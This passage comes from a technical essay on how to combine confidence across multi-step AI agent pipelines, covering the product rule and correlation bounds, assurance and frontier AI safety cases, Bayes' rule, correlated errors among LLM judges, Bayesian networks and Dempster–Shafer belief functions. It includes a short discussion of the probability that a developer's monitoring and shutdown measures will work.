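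A correlation of 1 would raise the joint probability to 0.90, the upper bound. The lower bound of 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of only −0.11, because two steps that each fail one time in ten can't have a strong negative correlation. The product, 0.81, is therefore at most 0.01 too high but could be as much as 0.09 too low, which makes multiplying true success rates a cautious choice for a short chain of reliable steps.

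With three or more steps, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the probability that every step succeeds. Suppose step 1 succeeds if one fair coin lands heads, step 2 succeeds if another does, and step 3 succeeds if the two coins match. Any two of these steps are independent. But all three succeed whenever both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4, while the product of the three steps' probabilities is 1/8. If step 3 instead succeeds when the coins differ, every pair is still independent, but the three steps never all succeed.

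Lin and colleagues get round this by correlating each step with a single event, that everything before it went right. If R_{k−1} is the probability of that event and ρ_k is the correlation, then

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1}).

The last factor grows as runs in which every earlier step succeeds become rarer. For a step with an overall success rate of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.1, the gap between q_k and p_k is 0.01 if the earlier steps all succeed in 90% of runs, and 0.04 if they all succeed in only 36%. Lin and colleagues prove that the product of true success rates can differ from the joint probability by at most the sum of the absolute gaps. This bound is useful mainly for short runs. In a run of twenty steps with success rates of 0.90, a correlation of about 0.13 raises the bound above 1, where it is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ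 by more than 1.

### Calibrated steps with a miscalibrated product

The product can be wrong even when the confidence at every step is well calibrated. Lin and colleagues prove this with two imaginary agents. Each takes two steps, and a single toss of a fair coin determines whether they succeed. With the first agent, both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. With the second, step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails. Every step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25 for both agents, but the first completes its task half the time and the second never does. As with the fair coins in the case against the minimum, no rule that uses only the step confidences can be right for both.

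The second agent is a problem only if a step counts as correct when it meets its own local goal. If a step instead counts as correct when a successful finish is still possible after it, the second agent's first step is never correct, because its success on heads guarantees that the next step fails. Calibrated confidence in that step is 0, and so is the product. Lin and colleagues conclude that this definition removes the mismatch, but I think it removes only half of it. The first agent's steps are still both correct on heads and both incorrect on tails, so the product is still 0.25 when the true probability of success is 0.5. Under this definition, a step can be correct only if all the earlier ones were, so the joint probability equals the success rate of the last step, which is also the lowest. The weakest-link rule is therefore exact, and the product is too low.

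### Overconfidence and correlation pull in opposite directions

When the product of an agent's reported confidences turns out wrong, two separate errors may be involved. Lin and colleagues separate them by comparing the reported product and the true joint probability with the product of the true success rates:

reported product − joint probability = (reported product − product of true rates) − (joint probability − product of true rates).

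The first bracket measures how far the reported confidences are from the true rates, and the second measures dependence between the steps. Suppose an agent reports 0.95 for each of two steps, each step is actually right 80% of the time, and the correlation is 0.5. The reported product is 0.90, the product of the true rates is 0.64, and the probability that both steps are right is 0.72. Overconfidence raises the estimate by 0.26 and ignoring the correlation lowers it by 0.08, so the estimate is 0.18 too high.

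Overconfidence in individual steps compounds as the number of steps grows. If an agent reports 0.95 for each of twenty independent steps that are really right 90% of the time, the reported product is 0.36 and the true joint probability is 0.12. Positive correlation between steps, which is likely when later steps use the results of earlier ones, has the opposite effect because it raises the true joint probability. A product that is much too high is therefore a sign of overconfident steps. In the one condition of Lin and colleagues' question-answering experiment where they measured a positive correlation, the error from overconfidence was roughly nine times as large as the error from ignoring correlation.

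The two errors can also cancel. If the agent in the two-step example had reported 0.85 for each step, the product would have been 0.72, the correct joint probability, even though both steps were overconfident. A developer who then recalibrated the steps to 0.80 would lower the product to 0.64 and make it less accurate. Developers therefore have reason to recheck the product against the outcomes of whole runs whenever the step confidences change.

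Some of the dependence disappears if confidence reflects the difficulty of each case. Suppose half the shop's requests are easy, and two steps always succeed on them. On the hard half, each step succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the other. Overall, each step succeeds 80% of the time, and both succeed in 68% of cases. An agent that reports 0.80 for every step is calibrated, but its product is 0.64. An agent that reports 1.0 on easy requests and 0.6 on hard ones gets products of 1.0 and 0.36, which are right for both groups. This doesn't help with other causes of correlation, such as a misread date that the agent copies from one step to the next.

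### Retries and recovery

The calculations so far apply to a run that succeeds only if every step does. If an agent can retry or make a new plan, the chain rule still gives the probability that no step fails, but the run can also succeed after a step fails.

Multiplying the confidence of every step in the log can lower the combined confidence when the agent corrects a poor step. Suppose a search returns a document to which the agent assigns a confidence of 0.30, so the agent rewords the search and finds one to which it assigns 0.95. The product is 0.285, which is lower than the 0.30 it would have had if it had kept the first document.

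A better approach is to treat a step and its retries as one unit. Suppose each attempt works 95% of the time, the agent detects four out of five failures, and a second attempt also works 95% of the time. The unit then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988. The probability that twenty independent units all succeed is 0.79, compared with 0.36 without retries. This improvement depends on the agent detecting its failures and on the second attempt not repeating the first one's mistake.

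Some failures also can't be undone. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong recipient. If an agent often repairs its own errors, a developer can avoid step labels by comparing an estimate made partway through the run with the task's final outcome.

### Sum of doubts

Safety engineers multiply confidences too. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some important property, and is also called a safety case when that property is safety. Evidence such as test results supports low-level claims, which support broader claims, up to a top claim such as "this system is safe to deploy". For Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking these arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed that the claims below each step should, as far as possible, logically entail the claim above it. The step often also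 needs a side-claim, for example that a list of hazards is complete. Confidence in the upper claim is then the product of the confidences in the claims below it, if those claims are independent.

Their alternative is the sum of doubts, where the doubt in a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The probability that at least one of several claims is false can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. In the refund case, the doubts are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which add up to 0.35, so joint confidence is at least 0.65. In general,

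1 − [(1 − c₁) + … + (1 − cₙ)] = c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1),

which is the lower Fréchet bound. If the result is negative, the bound is 0.

Adding up the doubts doesn't require the lower claims to be independent, but it does require them to entail the upper claim. If they merely suggest it, the upper claim can be false even when all the lower claims are true, and the sum leaves out this possibility. Bloomfield and Rushby were therefore mistaken in 2020 to recommend the sum for steps that are not deductive. Their derivation two years later does rely on entailment.

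*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives that derivation and calculates both measures for a step with five lower claims and a side-claim. If confidence in each of the six is 0.99, both methods give 0.94. If it is 0.90, the product is 0.53 and the sum of doubts gives 0.40. The methods nearly agree when the doubt d in each of n claims is small, because (1 − d)ⁿ is then close to 1 − nd.

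They then stacked such steps, with three lower claims and a side-claim at every step and a confidence of 0.99 in each item at the bottom. Multiplying these confidences and rounding at each level gave 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, 0.52 after three and 0.07 after four. Summing the doubts instead gives a confidence of 0 after four levels, which rest on 256 items. Both methods depend only on the number of items and the doubt in each, so the shape of the argument makes no difference.

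Adding detail to an argument lowers confidence only if the extra steps add doubt without reducing the doubt already there. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from aviation. For more critical aircraft software, the DO-178C standard requires developers to put a layer of detailed requirements between the high-level requirements and the code. This adds a step, but each step is smaller and easier to verify. To illustrate with invented numbers, one large step at 0.90 gives less confidence than two small ones at 0.98 each, whose product is 0.96.

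Bloomfield and Rushby also expected any good estimate to lie between the sum of doubts and the product, which for the refund would mean between 0.65 and 0.684. That range covers cases where one error makes others less likely, but it leaves out the values from 0.684 to 0.80, where one error makes others more likely. Those higher values are more plausible if one team or one document is behind several claims.

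### A safety case for a frontier AI system

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to part of an argument that deploying an AI system would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Their example concerns the claim that, if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appeared, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. It has three supporting claims:

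- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 given the evidence. Each claim has a side-claim, and so does the step that joins them, which makes seven inputs. Multiplying the inputs gave 0.2. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0. No assumption about dependence could make this argument strong, because the joint probability can't exceed the lowest input, 0.6.

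Barrett and colleagues then calculated how much confidence each input would need for confidence in the claim to reach 95%. If all seven inputs are equal, each must be 99.29% under the sum of doubts or 99.27% under the product. They expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about future events. The example is also only a small part of a full safety case.

These percentages are somewhat pessimistic if failures tend to coincide. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and people may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. If all seven inputs failed together, 95% for each would be enough, but a developer would need evidence of that overlap before relying on it. Without such evidence, each input needs about 99.3% to guarantee the target. Barrett and colleagues wrongly describe the sum of doubts as also assuming independence. Subtracting that sum from 100%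 gives a valid lower bound under any dependence, and the bound is exact when no two failures coincide.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their general recommendation of both methods. They now choose a formula according to how the supporting claims are related, and they use Barrett and colleagues' example to show when multiplication is right. In that example, the second claim is about what happens after a detection, and the third is about what happens after a revision. If the confidences are conditional in the same way, multiplying them is an application of the chain rule. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidences of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, which take each claim's side-claims into account, and get 21.8%. They call this figure exact, but it is exact only given those inputs, which Barrett and colleagues had chosen for illustration.

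Another of their examples shows how much conditional probabilities can change the result. Three claims have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Subtracting the sum of their doubts from 1 gives 0.55, and multiplying the confidences gives 0.612. But if the second claim has a probability of 0.89 given the first, and the third has a probability of 0.95 given both, the chain rule gives 0.761. This is well above the range where Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier expected good estimates to lie. For more complicated dependencies, they recommend Bayesian networks, which record how each claim's probability depends on others.

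They now take a weighted average of the confidences when an argument divides the possible situations among its supporting claims, for example with one claim per hazard. If the confidences are 90%, 95% and 80% for three situations that carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, the average is 90.5%. This is the probability that the system will handle the situation that arises, provided exactly one does. The probability that it can handle all three is lower, at most 80%.

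Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined twelve earlier methods of quantifying confidence in assurance cases, found a related problem with averages. If one claim has a confidence of 95% and another 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the first claim into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%, although the weak claim has not changed. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that arguments usually divide naturally, so the number of parts is seldom arbitrary. They also check an argument's logic before calculating anything, and they would expect a claim with very low confidence to fail that check.

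### The lottery and the preface

This check requires assessors to accept each claim as true or reject it, and two philosophical paradoxes show why accepting claims one at a time is risky. In the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961, someone accepts every claim whose probability is above a high threshold, such as 0.99, and everything that follows from those claims together. In the million-ticket lottery that Pollock's theory of defeat had to handle, this person concludes that no ticket will win.

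The product rule also fails for a lottery in which exactly one of a million tickets wins. Multiplying a million probabilities of 0.999999 gives about 0.37, but the probability that every ticket loses is 0, the lower Fréchet bound. The tickets are not independent, because each losing ticket makes the others slightly more likely to win. The same problem arises for an agent with twenty steps, each with a 0.95 probability of success, if exactly one step fails in every run. The product is about 0.36, but the probability that every step succeeds is 0.

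David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, is closer to an ordinary pipeline. An author has checked and believes every claim in a book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains some mistakes. Unlike in the lottery, nothing guarantees a mistake. But if the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.05. The author can therefore reasonably believe each claim while doubting that they are all true.

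Both paradoxes disappear if the person stops accepting a conjunction just because each of its parts is well supported, which was Kyburg's own solution. A pipeline makes the mistake of accepting such a conjunction if it passes every step with confidence above 0.90 and then treats the result as settled. Twenty steps at 0.95 would all pass, and because people tend to overestimate the probability of long conjunctions, a supervisor who sees twenty passes may not notice the problem.

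An assessor who accepts all 256 items in Bloomfield and Rushby's four-level argument may also have good reason to believe that at least one is false, like the author in Makinson's preface paradox. Bloomfield and Rushby still treat logical soundness as the main test and the numbers as a supplement. Checking the logic can reveal a missing premise, which multiplying confidences would not. But an argument that rests on five independent items and one that rests on 256 can both pass the check, even though, at 0.99 confidence per item, the joint confidence is 0.95 for the first and less than 0.08 for the second.

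## Updating on evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule determines how much each piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. It applies to parallel evidence, such as the shop's two fraud checks on whether the customer is genuine, whereas the product rule applies to serial steps.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.50 is odds of 1 and 0.80 is odds of 4. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards:

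posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again by its own ratio, provided that the two pieces are conditionally independent. The fraud checks meet this condition if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other, both among genuine customers and among fraudulent ones.

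### Combining the two fraud checks

Suppose half the customers are genuine, and each check gives the right verdict 70% of the time, for genuine and fraudulent customers alike. A verdict of "genuine" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.30 = 7/3. Two independent verdicts of "genuine" raise the odds that a customer is genuine from 1 to 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.44, a probability of 0.84. The weakest-link rule gives 0.70, and the product rule gives 0.49.

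Out of 100 cases, both checks are right in 49, both are wrong in 9, and they disagree in 42. The agent has seen them agree, so it can discard the 42 disagreements. The verdict is right in 49 of the remaining 58 cases, or 84%.

The product, 0.49, is the share of all 100 cases in which both checks are right. It would be the relevant number if the refund required both checks to be right, but the manager wants to know how often the customer is genuine when both checks say so. The formula a + b − ab, which Gilda and Gilda use for quality reviews, gives 0.91, the share of cases in which at least one check is right. This is too high because it includes the 42 cases in which the checks disagree.

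A check that finds nothing can also be evidence. If a check flags 60% of fraudulent customers and 10% of genuine ones, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.40 = 2.25 in favour of the customer being genuine. *Split the Labor* (2026) applies this when pooling sources, so a source's failure to assert an answer counts against that answer.

### A reported probability already contains a prior

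Many tools report a probability rather than a verdict with a known error rate. This probability is a posterior, so it combines the tool's evidence with the tool's prior. A developer can recover the likelihood ratio by converting the probability to odds and dividing by the prior odds.

If each fraud check started from even odds, a report of 0.70 has a ratio of 7/3, as before. But suppose 95% of the shop's customers are genuine and each check already accounts for this. The prior odds are 19, so the ratio is (7/3)/19, or about 0.123. The report of 0.70 is then a warning, because the check's evidence lowered the probability from 0.95. Two independent warnings like this give odds of 19 × 0.123² = 0.29 that the customer is genuine, so the customer is probably a fraud.

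| Prior inside each report of 0.70 | Share of this shop's customers who are genuine | Probability that this customer is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.22 |

Counting the prior twice can also make favourable evidence look too strong. In an example from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), the prior is 0.80 and two experts each report a probability of 8/9, or odds of 8. Multiplying their odds gives 64, or a probability of 0.985, but this counts the prior odds of 4 twice. Dividing by 4 once gives 16, or 0.941. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) multiplies agents' posteriors directly, but it assumes a uniform prior, so no division is needed.

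When a language model writes "70% confident", the prior behind that figure is unknown. A developer with labelled cases doesn't need to know it, because they can treat the statement itself as evidence. If the model gives a figure near 70% for 30% of genuine customers and 10% of fraudulent ones, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the customer being genuine. This method also corrects for overconfidence, because the ratio comes from the labelled cases and not from the stated figure.

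### Counting one source several times

A source with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises even odds to a probability of 0.80. If a pipeline counts that source three times as though each were independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the probability 0.985. This could happen if the refund agent's search returns a policy page, a help article copied from it and a forum post that quotes it. The article and the post should each have a ratio of 1, since they would match the page whether or not the page was right. The arithmetic is the same whether someone made the copies innocently or to influence the agent.

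Most related sources are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial cases in which they could calculate the right answer. Each case has two sources, and each source issues three reports that are individually right 65% of the time. When all three reports from one source agree, their combined weight depends on the correlation between their errors:

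| Correlation between reports | Weight, in independent reports | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. This is exactly right for copies but discards evidence in every other case. With uncorrelated reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. GPT-6 Luna followed it in 165 of the 744, and its answers improved. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when reports were independent and better when they were copies. A developer therefore needs to know how the sources are related and how the model weighs them without the instruction.

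### Effective sample size

For larger groups, a standard approximation converts n correlated sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so a group with a correlation of 0.4 can never be worth more than 2.5 independent sources.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) did the same for models that chose the better of two responses.

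| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges built from five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, and the annotators were almost evenly split on some items, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

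Choosing models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues' trio of frontier models came from different companies and were each 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning are plausible causes.

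*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74–0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures exaggerate the models' shared blind spots because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who always answered 0.5 would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

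Agents become less independent when they read each other's answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of an open model answer questions, read each other's responses and revise. In a control condition, each copy reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds. After twelve rounds, the three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control condition. In the shorter main runs, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after solitary reflection. A pipeline that uses agreement as evidence should therefore record each agent's answer before the agents communicate. Lin and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that updates from several agents can simply be added up only if the agents are conditionally independent, and that communication generally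 removes this independence.

To apply the correction, a developer raises each likelihood ratio to the power of the effective number of sources divided by the actual number, n. Three sources with a ratio of 4 and an error correlation of 0.56 have a combined ratio of about 4^1.41 = 7.1, which gives a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.985. The formula is exact only for normally distributed errors. For the yes-or-no reports of Shao and colleagues, it gives a weight of 1.88 at a correlation of 0.3, but the exact weight is 1.70.

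The correction also gives little help in choosing an answer. Kohli found that established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the mixed panel of eleven models had the largest effective number, but the majority vote of the three frontier models was more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%).

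A second checker's accuracy can matter more than its independence, because models that often err will often err together by chance. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of probe, choosing the pair from different model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

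### A small network for the refund

A Bayesian network can handle the refund pipeline's serial steps and parallel evidence together. It is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those it directly affects. Each fact has a table giving its probability for each combination of values of the facts that point to it.

In the refund network, "the customer is genuine" has an arrow to each fraud check. "The refund is justified" has arrows from four facts: the receipt is right, the clause is right, the judgement is right, and the customer is genuine. It is true only if all four are. With even prior odds, the fraud checks give the customer a probability of 0.845. If the other facts are independent, the refund is justified with probability

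0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.845 = 0.58.

Multiplying all five original confidences would have given 0.34. If both checks repeat the same record in a shared database, the customer's probability is 0.70 and the refund's probability falls to 0.48.

A network also lets us infer the likely causes of a failure. If an auditor finds that the refund was not justified, the probability of each fault rises, since at least one must have occurred. Now suppose a second reader, who flags 80% of wrong clauses and 10% of right ones, flags this clause.

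| Fault | Before the audit | Refund not justified | Clause also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement wrong | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Customer not genuine | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Clause wrong | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Receipt misread | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The columns add up to more than the probability of a failure because several faults can occur together. After the audit, the judgement is the most likely fault. The flag moves suspicion to the clause and makes the other faults less likely, since a wrong clause is enough to explain the failure.

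This diagnosis depends on the assumption that any fault makes the conclusion false. Suppose instead that a fraudulent customer is never owed a refund, but a genuine one is still owed it half the time when one of the three document steps has failed. Confidence in the conclusion is then 0.845 × (0.684 + 0.316 × 0.5) = 0.71. If the refund turns out not to be owed, fraud becomes the most likely fault, with a probability of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for the judgement.

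### Networks and inherited uncertainty in real agents

Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, tested a network on agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The network has nodes for a planner, an evaluator and a generator that writes the answer, plus an overall node that succeeds only if all three do. The confidence of the planner and the evaluator comes from how much their outputs vary across repeated runs, and the generator's comes from asking it whether its answer is correct. Unless the network also links the three stages to each other, its result is the product of their confidences.

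| Benchmark and model | AUROC, generator alone | AUROC, network | ECE, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The network did slightly better than the generator's score on HotpotQA and slightly worse on StrategyQA, with 200 questions in each test. On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's scores ranked answers worse than chance, but a gate that requires all three stages to pass gives them as much influence as the generator's score. The network also greatly overestimated the probability of failure on StrategyQA. It was better calibrated on HotpotQA, perhaps partly by luck, because the models got more of those questions wrong and so a pessimistic rule was closer to the actual failure rate.

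Donaldson and colleagues suggest learning from data how often a failure at each stage leads to a wrong answer, and recalibrating the generator's score on separate questions. They also present the network as a way to locate faults, but they tested only how well it predicted wrong answers, so it remains unknown whether it can identify the stage that failed.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, take a different approach, which separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, can be split in this way:

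total uncertainty at a step = uncertainty left once the earlier decisions are fixed + uncertainty that comes from the earlier decisions varying.

If the refund agent picks different clauses in different runs but always reaches the same judgement about a given clause, all the uncertainty in its judgement is inherited from the choice of clause. A confidence score measured only at the judgement step would miss this uncertainty.

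Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions, so UProp estimates it from how much the earlier decisions vary, running the agent ten times and sampling ten possible decisions at every step. On a benchmark of tasks in a Linux system, it reached an average AUROC of 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best existing method averaged over steps. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points.

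UProp's estimate measures how much earlier decisions vary, but not whether that variation affects the later decision. If two clauses lead to the same judgement, the true inherited uncertainty is zero, but UProp still counts the variation between them. Its output is a ranking score, not a probability.

### The case for Bayes-consistent orchestration

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) that Bayes' rule fits most naturally in the controller, the program that directs the agents. Language models often violate the rules of Bayesian updating, and making them follow those rules internally is computationally demanding and perhaps unnecessary. The controller can instead treat each model's message as evidence about a simple fact, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It estimates from past tasks how probable the fact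 is given that kind of message, divides out the prior, and updates its own probability.

The controller also raises each likelihood ratio to a power that reflects how much it trusts the source. A power below 1 weakens the evidence, which is one way to handle unreliable or correlated agents.

The main expected benefit is better decisions about what to do next. Suppose the shop pays only when the probability that a customer is genuine exceeds 0.90, and the two checks have put it at 0.84. A third independent check of the same quality would raise the probability to 0.93 or lower it to 0.70, so it could change the decision and may be worth running. If the threshold were 0.95, the shop would not pay after either result, and the third check would be useful only if a fourth could follow.

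Papamarkou and colleagues offer design patterns but no experiments. They accept that simple prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that other methods, such as reinforcement learning, can produce good decisions without an explicit probability. They argue, however, that long tasks where errors have serious consequences need a way to judge whether more information is worth the effort of getting it. That is reasonable, but a controller that uses badly estimated likelihood ratios could make worse decisions than a fixed workflow.

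*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies the proposal to a forecasting agent and uses a language model to estimate the likelihoods. The agent keeps a written summary of the evidence so far, and the method removes the current probability from that summary before passing it to the model. Otherwise that probability might influence the likelihood estimates, and the update would count the old evidence again.

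### Coherent components with incoherent totals

Without a single controller's belief, the probabilities in a pipeline may be inconsistent. If one agent gives a Republican victory a probability of 0.6 and another gives a Democratic victory 0.6, each number is reasonable alone, but the outcomes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to more than 1. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one example, four specialists each estimated the probability that a different sector would produce the year's largest American AI stock-market launch. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50.

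The main experiment used 1,876 sets of logically related questions and four models. Kotawala first adjusted each model's own answers to be consistent with each other, then assigned each question at random to one of the models. The combined answers were still inconsistent in 94% of the sets where exactly one outcome had to occur, 66% of the sets that paired a claim with its negation, 43% of those that involved "or" and 33% of those that involved "and". On the sets with exactly one true outcome, a panel of stronger, frontier models produced inconsistencies that were 39% smaller on average but no rarer, occurring in 97.8% of 268 cases.

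These percentages count even tiny discrepancies. In half the sets for which outcomes were known, the inconsistency was so small that correcting it made no measurable difference. Assigning specialists at random also exaggerates the problem. When a planning model chose them for 20 sets, all 20 were still inconsistent, but the average discrepancy was about half as large.

Kotawala corrects the combined probabilities by replacing them with the nearest consistent ones, so 0.6 and 0.6 become 0.5 and 0.5. Over 1,770 resolved questions, this lowered the Brier score by 0.018 and improved simulated betting returns by 0.115 nats per bet, or about 12% more money. The betting gain was for a bettor who divided the stake in proportion to the stated probabilities. It shrank to 0.006 nats with betting rules that already correct the inconsistency.

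Prompting was less effective than the mathematical repair. Giving the specialists search results slightly increased the average inconsistency, and asking another language model to reconcile the numbers left 15% of the sets with a substantial discrepancy. The mathematical repair removed the inconsistency completely, but only because Kotawala supplied the list of logical relations. In an ordinary agent's transcript, someone would first have to find them. The repair also doesn't establish which component had the better evidence. If the agent that gave the Republicans 0.6 had read a new poll and the other had not, 0.5 for each would be consistent but would give the new poll no extra weight.

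### What the calculations require

Bayes' rule needs more information than the weakest-link or product rule, and the shop has to supply it. The dependence between steps is the hardest part to specify. A complete description of twenty yes-or-no steps takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 probabilities. If each step depends directly only on the one before it, 39 are enough, but the calculation then ignores any cause that affects steps far apart, such as a misread date that the agent uses twice.

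Estimating a likelihood ratio requires labelled examples of both successes and failures, and failures can be rare. Suppose a fraud check passes 90% of genuine customers and 4 of the 10 known fraudulent ones. The estimated likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.90/0.40 = 2.25. But with only ten fraudulent customers, their true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.69, which puts the ratio between 1.3 and 5.3. Passing two such checks could multiply the odds that a customer is genuine by anything from less than 2 to 28.

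Some errors that models share can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models' outputs both accepted were false, and this method could prove an error rate of at least 11%. The method gives only a minimum because it misses every case in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

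More elaborate corrections for correlated errors may not be worth the labelling effort. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples from each of eight factual datasets to choose between majority voting and methods designed for correlated errors, and selected majority voting every time. Labels are still useful for deciding how much confidence to place in a majority answer.

The prior is often less of an obstacle. A shop with no fraud records can't estimate what share of its customers are genuine, but it can test whether the exact share would change its decision. If two independent checks, each right 70% of the time, both find a customer genuine, the probability that the customer is genuine exceeds 0.80 for any prior above about 0.42. A shop that is sure most of its customers are genuine can therefore apply a threshold of 0.80 without a more exact estimate.

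## Combining evidence with Dempster–Shafer theory

If a fraud check gives "genuine" a probability of 0.70, probability theory assigns the other 0.30 to "not genuine". In Dempster–Shafer theory, that 0.30 can remain uncommitted. Arthur Dempster developed the underlying mathematics for statistical inference in 1967, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976. The theory is now used in areas including information fusion, machine learning and risk analysis, as Pichon notes in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (2025).

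### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. For the shop's customer, the list is "genuine" and "not genuine". A mass function m divides a total of 1 among sets of these possibilities, and the empty set gets none. Mass on the set containing both means "don't know", because it supports neither over the other.

Belief in a claim A is the total mass on sets that imply it. Plausibility is the total mass on sets that are compatible with it:

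Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B inside A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A).

If a check puts 0.70 on "genuine" and 0.30 on "don't know", belief in "genuine" is 0.70 and its plausibility is 1. Belief in "not genuine" is 0 and its plausibility is 0.30.

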